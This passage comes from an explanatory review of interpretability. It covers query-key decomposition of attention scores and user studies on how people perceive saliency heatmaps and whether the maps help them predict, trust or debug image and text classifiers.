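The second column is zero because the keys of matching items differ from those of the other items only in their first entry. In real models, a standard matrix decomposition finds the few directions that account for nearly all of $\Delta C$.

Lee and colleagues applied this to attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. They swapped the category parts of the keys of two items from different categories. In 1,000 test prompts, this moved much of the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads probably also use other features.

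They also studied prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask where one of them is, such as the jam. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the list or by the word "jam" itself. Exchanging either kind of information moved some of the attention to another box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Since the dot product is a sum, they could also divide each score, before the softmax, into three parts:

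$$q\cdot k = q_{\text{order}}\cdot k + q_{\text{word}}\cdot k + q_{\text{rest}}\cdot k.$$

If one box's score of 4 splits into 1 for order, 2.5 for the word and 0.5 for the remainder, the word accounts for most of the score and an eighth is unexplained. If the directions for order and word overlap, the split depends on which one the researcher removes first. In one of their examples, the head partly matched the wrong boxes, which someone looking only at the final weights could easily have missed.

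These interventions are better evidence than inspection by eye, because they change the proposed reason for the attention and measure where the head then attends. They don't measure whether the model's answer changes.

The method also requires researchers to know which feature they are looking for. Lee and colleagues cite other work, including a 2025 study by Kamath and colleagues, that starts from features found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a long list. These features still need descriptions, which language models now often write and check. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer for finding mistakes in these descriptions, which three experts tried on 16,384 features. If a feature's description is wrong, a correct query-key calculation may still give a misleading reason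 for the attention.

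## What people take from heatmaps

Even when a heatmap is faithful to the model, readers may misjudge the scores behind its colours, or read them correctly and still do no better at the task they wanted the map for. Researchers study these two problems separately. They test perception by asking people how important a highlighted word looks, and usefulness by comparing how well people do a task with and without heatmaps.

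### How people read coloured words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with words coloured as in a heatmap. They presented the colours as an explanation of how a model judged each sentence's sentiment. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings.

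The scores behind the colours were random, so a long or emotional word was as likely to be pale as dark, and any link between a word's length and its rating had to come from the reader. The researchers fitted a statistical model with a separate curve for each factor and accounted for some people giving higher ratings than others.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so people broadly read the maps as intended. But several other things also changed the ratings:

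- *Word length.* Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. The rise may come from the larger coloured area of a longer word.
- *Sentence length.* Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- *Sentiment.* Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings.
- *Rank.* A word got a lower rating if other words in the sentence were darker, even if its own colour was the same.
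- *Order.* Ratings crept up over the course of the session.

Some participants mixed their own opinion with what the colours showed. One saw a full stop coloured red and rated it only 3, because they were unsure why a full stop would matter. If the model relied on punctuation, this reader would have underrated the most informative part of the map.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. Sentence length and order affected them in the first two, and sentiment only in the first.

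The third study also compared coloured words with bar charts, which give every word the same space and show where zero and the maximum are. The bar charts removed the effect of word length almost completely, but most of the other biases remained, including the effect of rank, which the researchers had expected the charts to remove. They also tried correcting the colours by darkening words that people tend to underrate and lightening those they overrate. This removed the upward drift during the session but introduced a new distortion related to word length.

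Neighbouring words matter too. In a phrase such as "New York", a reader may not judge the colour of "York" separately from that of "New". Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested this with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. These are some of the results for random scores:

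| Factor | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the word | 580.89 | < 0.0001 |
| Word length | 16.44 | < 0.0001 |
| Left neighbour, unrelated | 1.50 | 0.002 |
| Left neighbour, same phrase | 0.51 | 0.038 |
| Right neighbour, unrelated | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Right neighbour, same phrase | 0.00 | 0.578 |

The F statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how many points it adds to a rating. The neighbours' influence was detectable but seems weak compared with that of the word's own colour, and two of the three significant results only just passed the usual 0.05 threshold.

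A moderately coloured word seemed more important when the word to its left was darker and in the same phrase, but less important by comparison when a darker neighbour was unrelated. Neighbours also had an effect with SHAP scores, but within a phrase it came from the word on the right. Neighbours fairly clearly affect how important a word seems to readers, but how they do so is not yet predictable. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words at all.

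Asking people whether they understand a map doesn't reveal such errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians. In one, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output, and how well they understood each kind often differed from how well they thought they did.

### Predicting what a network will do

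Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a particular animal, either a cat or a horse, in each of 14 photographs. Participants could first study 12 similar photographs with the network's result for each. Half of them also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they had to make a prediction about.

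Participants were right 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without them (p = 0.045), which is a small benefit. The network had detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in nine of every 12 examples and in ten of the 14 test photographs, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

Participants were worst at predicting the network's errors. With maps, they correctly predicted 43.8% of the cases in which the network missed an animal and 49.2% of those in which it detected one that wasn't there, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The maps probably didn't cause these low scores, because the averages for all participants, with and without maps, were even lower, at 36.7% and 46.9%. Participants mostly overestimated the network, expecting it to be right 67.3% of the time when it was right in only 42.9% of the test photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues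 caution that their design does not allow firm conclusions about separate types of error.

The maps also changed which features people thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of the features participants named had a definite place on or near the animal, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% without maps. Participants without maps more often named general properties such as colour or the background. A network may well depend on the brightness or contrast of the whole picture, but a heatmap has no single place to show this, so it may lead people to overlook such properties.

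A single heatmap also can't show that either of two regions would be enough on its own for the model's prediction. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that preserved at least 90% of a network's confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for 80% of the photographs, and many photographs had several such groups.

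They then showed 60 students a photograph and two copies with different parts covered, and asked which copy the network would classify more confidently. Out of ten questions, students with a Grad-CAM map got 5.3 right on average and students with a map from another method got 5.4, while guessing would give 5. A third group saw a graph of several sufficient regions, along with the network's confidence after the removal of single patches, and got 8.6 right. The test favoured the graph, which shows almost exactly the information needed to answer the questions. Still, the single maps helped surprisingly little with a question about covering parts of the picture. Students who used them were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

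Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured whether people's trust in a network was justified. By "attention" they mean heatmaps, not a transformer's attention weights. They recorded how many of the network's correct classifications each participant expected to be correct, and how many of its errors each participant expected to be errors. They divided 180 people without a background in AI into nine groups and showed every group a network's classifications of birds. Five groups also saw heatmaps, each from a different method, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. Three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw none.

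None of the heatmap groups differed significantly from the group without explanations. People given two other kinds of explanation did significantly better than those given heatmaps. One kind shows how much a concept such as stripes matters to the network, and the other shows what would have to change in the picture for the network to give a different answer. The paper's title goes further than this evidence. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found.

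### Which tasks benefit

The most complete overview comes from Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of image heatmaps from 52 publications. In 47 of these studies, the researchers compared maps with no maps. Benefits appeared in 26 of the 47, no effect in 33 and harm in 14. The numbers overlap because one study can have several results, and they don't show how large the effects were. The task explains much of the variation:

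| Task | Usual result with maps |
|---|---|
| Detecting that a network relies on a flaw in its data | Better |
| Learning how a network tells two similar classes apart | Better |
| Understanding why a network confuses two similar classes | No better |
| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying medical or sonar images as an expert | Usually no better |
| Learning to classify, with maps as feedback | Better |
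| Choosing chess moves | Better with one method, worse with two |

Müller argues that maps help when people need to know *where* something is. If two kinds of leaf differ in one visible spot, a map that highlights it is useful. But when a network confuses two similar species of fox, the map may look almost the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't show why the network confuses them.

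Maps usually helped people judge the network when it was wrong, for instance by revealing that it relied on the background, but they helped people judge the picture only when the network was right. In one medical study, maps made physicians more accurate when the disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images. In chess, the two methods that made players worse highlighted either too few positions or too many.

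Müller deliberately included studies of any quality, and only 52.9% of them reported statistical tests. The pattern across tasks is therefore more convincing than any single row of the table.

Two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) support the idea that location matters. Factory workers looked for defective electronic products, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Both tasks involve finding something in a picture. All participants saw an AI system's score, and some also saw a heatmap. Those who saw the heatmap performed better, and the score alone can't explain the difference because everyone saw it.

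Other medical results are less encouraging. In one of the more reliable studies that Ud Din and colleagues review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The further gain from the map was not statistically significant. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

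*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a 2026 paper, reports a much better result. Three radiologists read 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already seen the scans by the time they read them with the maps, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity.

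Heatmaps don't always impress experts. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists examined maps for a muscle disease and complained about "very broad and generic" highlights. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Such distrust may be safer than unfounded trust, but it doesn't help with a diagnosis.

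### Why a convincing map can mislead

A heatmap shows a location but not what the network responded to there. If a map for a portrait highlights the eyes, the network might have responded to their shape, the distance between them, a pair of glasses or a reflection. The map could look the same in each case, so readers have to supply the reason themselves, and they naturally choose one that makes sense to a person.

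*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a case from a study with clinical geneticists in which an AI system correctly recognised Noonan syndrome in a face and the heatmap highlighted the region around the eyes. A medical expert on the research team said the map helped emphasise the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The network may have used this sign, but the map is equally consistent with it using another feature in the same place. Participants who saw the explanation improved more on this case than those who saw only the AI's prediction, so the map may have been useful even if the network did not rely on the slant.

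An attractive map makes this guesswork easier. If the highlights form a clean patch on a dog's face, a reader can conclude that the network recognises the face, and may then also assume its answer is right. A grainy map with highlights all over the picture suggests no simple explanation, so readers may remain doubtful.

Bhusal and colleagues measured how cleaner maps affect trust. They asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps from ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with the added blurring layer, without telling them which type of network produced each map. The students rated their trust by indicating, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the explanation made them trust the classification.

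| Training | Trust | Accuracy on clothing | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students trusted the classifications of the less accurate networks more. They may have been right about the maps, because the cleanest ones did slightly better than the ordinary ones in a pixel-removal test. The adversarially trained networks also performed far better on deliberately altered images. But the ratings suggest that people may wrongly take a clean map as evidence that a network is usually right.

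Müller describes several studies in which this kind of trust led to mistakes. People tended to assume that the AI was correct when its map highlighted informative areas. Maps that were easy to use could lead people to repeat the AI's errors, and in one study, well-placed highlights made them agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Other studies found that distorting the maps made little difference to people's performance. A more attractive map may mislead people more, but researchers have not shown this for every task.

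The medical studies show a similar gap between trust and safety. Explanations, not all of them heatmaps, increased clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting the AI's errors. Two of the six found an improvement, and both used explanations designed to make clinicians question the AI.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, mainly because it did not connect the words to any reasoning. One asked for a short note beside the highlights explaining why they were relevant. A few liked highlighting as a quick aid when they didn't need much depth, and several suggested combining it with a written explanation. A written reason would spare readers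 from guessing, but it would need its own test of faithfulness, since a language model can write a convincing reason that doesn't reflect how the classifier works.

### Shortcuts that maps exposed

Not knowing why a network responded to a highlighted region matters much less when the region should be irrelevant. Suppose a heatmap for a photograph of a mole highlights a pen mark that a doctor made beside it. A developer doesn't need to know whether the network responded to the ink's colour or its shape, because neither should affect the diagnosis. The location alone is enough to warn the developer of a problem, as it was when heatmaps revealed that a classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture.

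People without special training can also notice such shortcuts. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a classifier to rely on snow by using pictures of wolves with snow in the background and huskies without it. Participants first judged the classifier from its predictions alone, then saw the explanations and rightly trusted it less. The shortcut was obvious and the classifier had only two classes, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with a subtler problem.

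Müller found the most consistent evidence for maps in tasks of this kind. Professional developers said in interviews that maps helped them spot unreasonable highlights and test ideas about what a model was using. In experiments, people with maps were more likely to report a bias and less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, though they did not reject the biased models completely. The maps helped people find misleading associations in the training data, such as a background that usually accompanies one class, but not wrong labels or weights that the researchers had reset.

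In one experiment, Grad-CAM maps helped people recognise that a model relied on an artefact in the data, while people with Integrated Gradients maps did no better than guessing. Maps were also less useful for establishing that a model did *not* rely on an artefact. In another experiment, some participants could not tell from the maps whether a network used the picture itself or a caption printed on it.

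Heatmaps can also give false alarms, as with the uninformative watermark in Clark and colleagues' pictures of cats and dogs. A highlighted watermark is therefore a good reason to investigate a network, but it doesn't prove that the network learned a shortcut.

According to studies in Müller's review, developers who find one real fault may stop looking for others, and a few striking maps don't show whether a problem affects the whole dataset.
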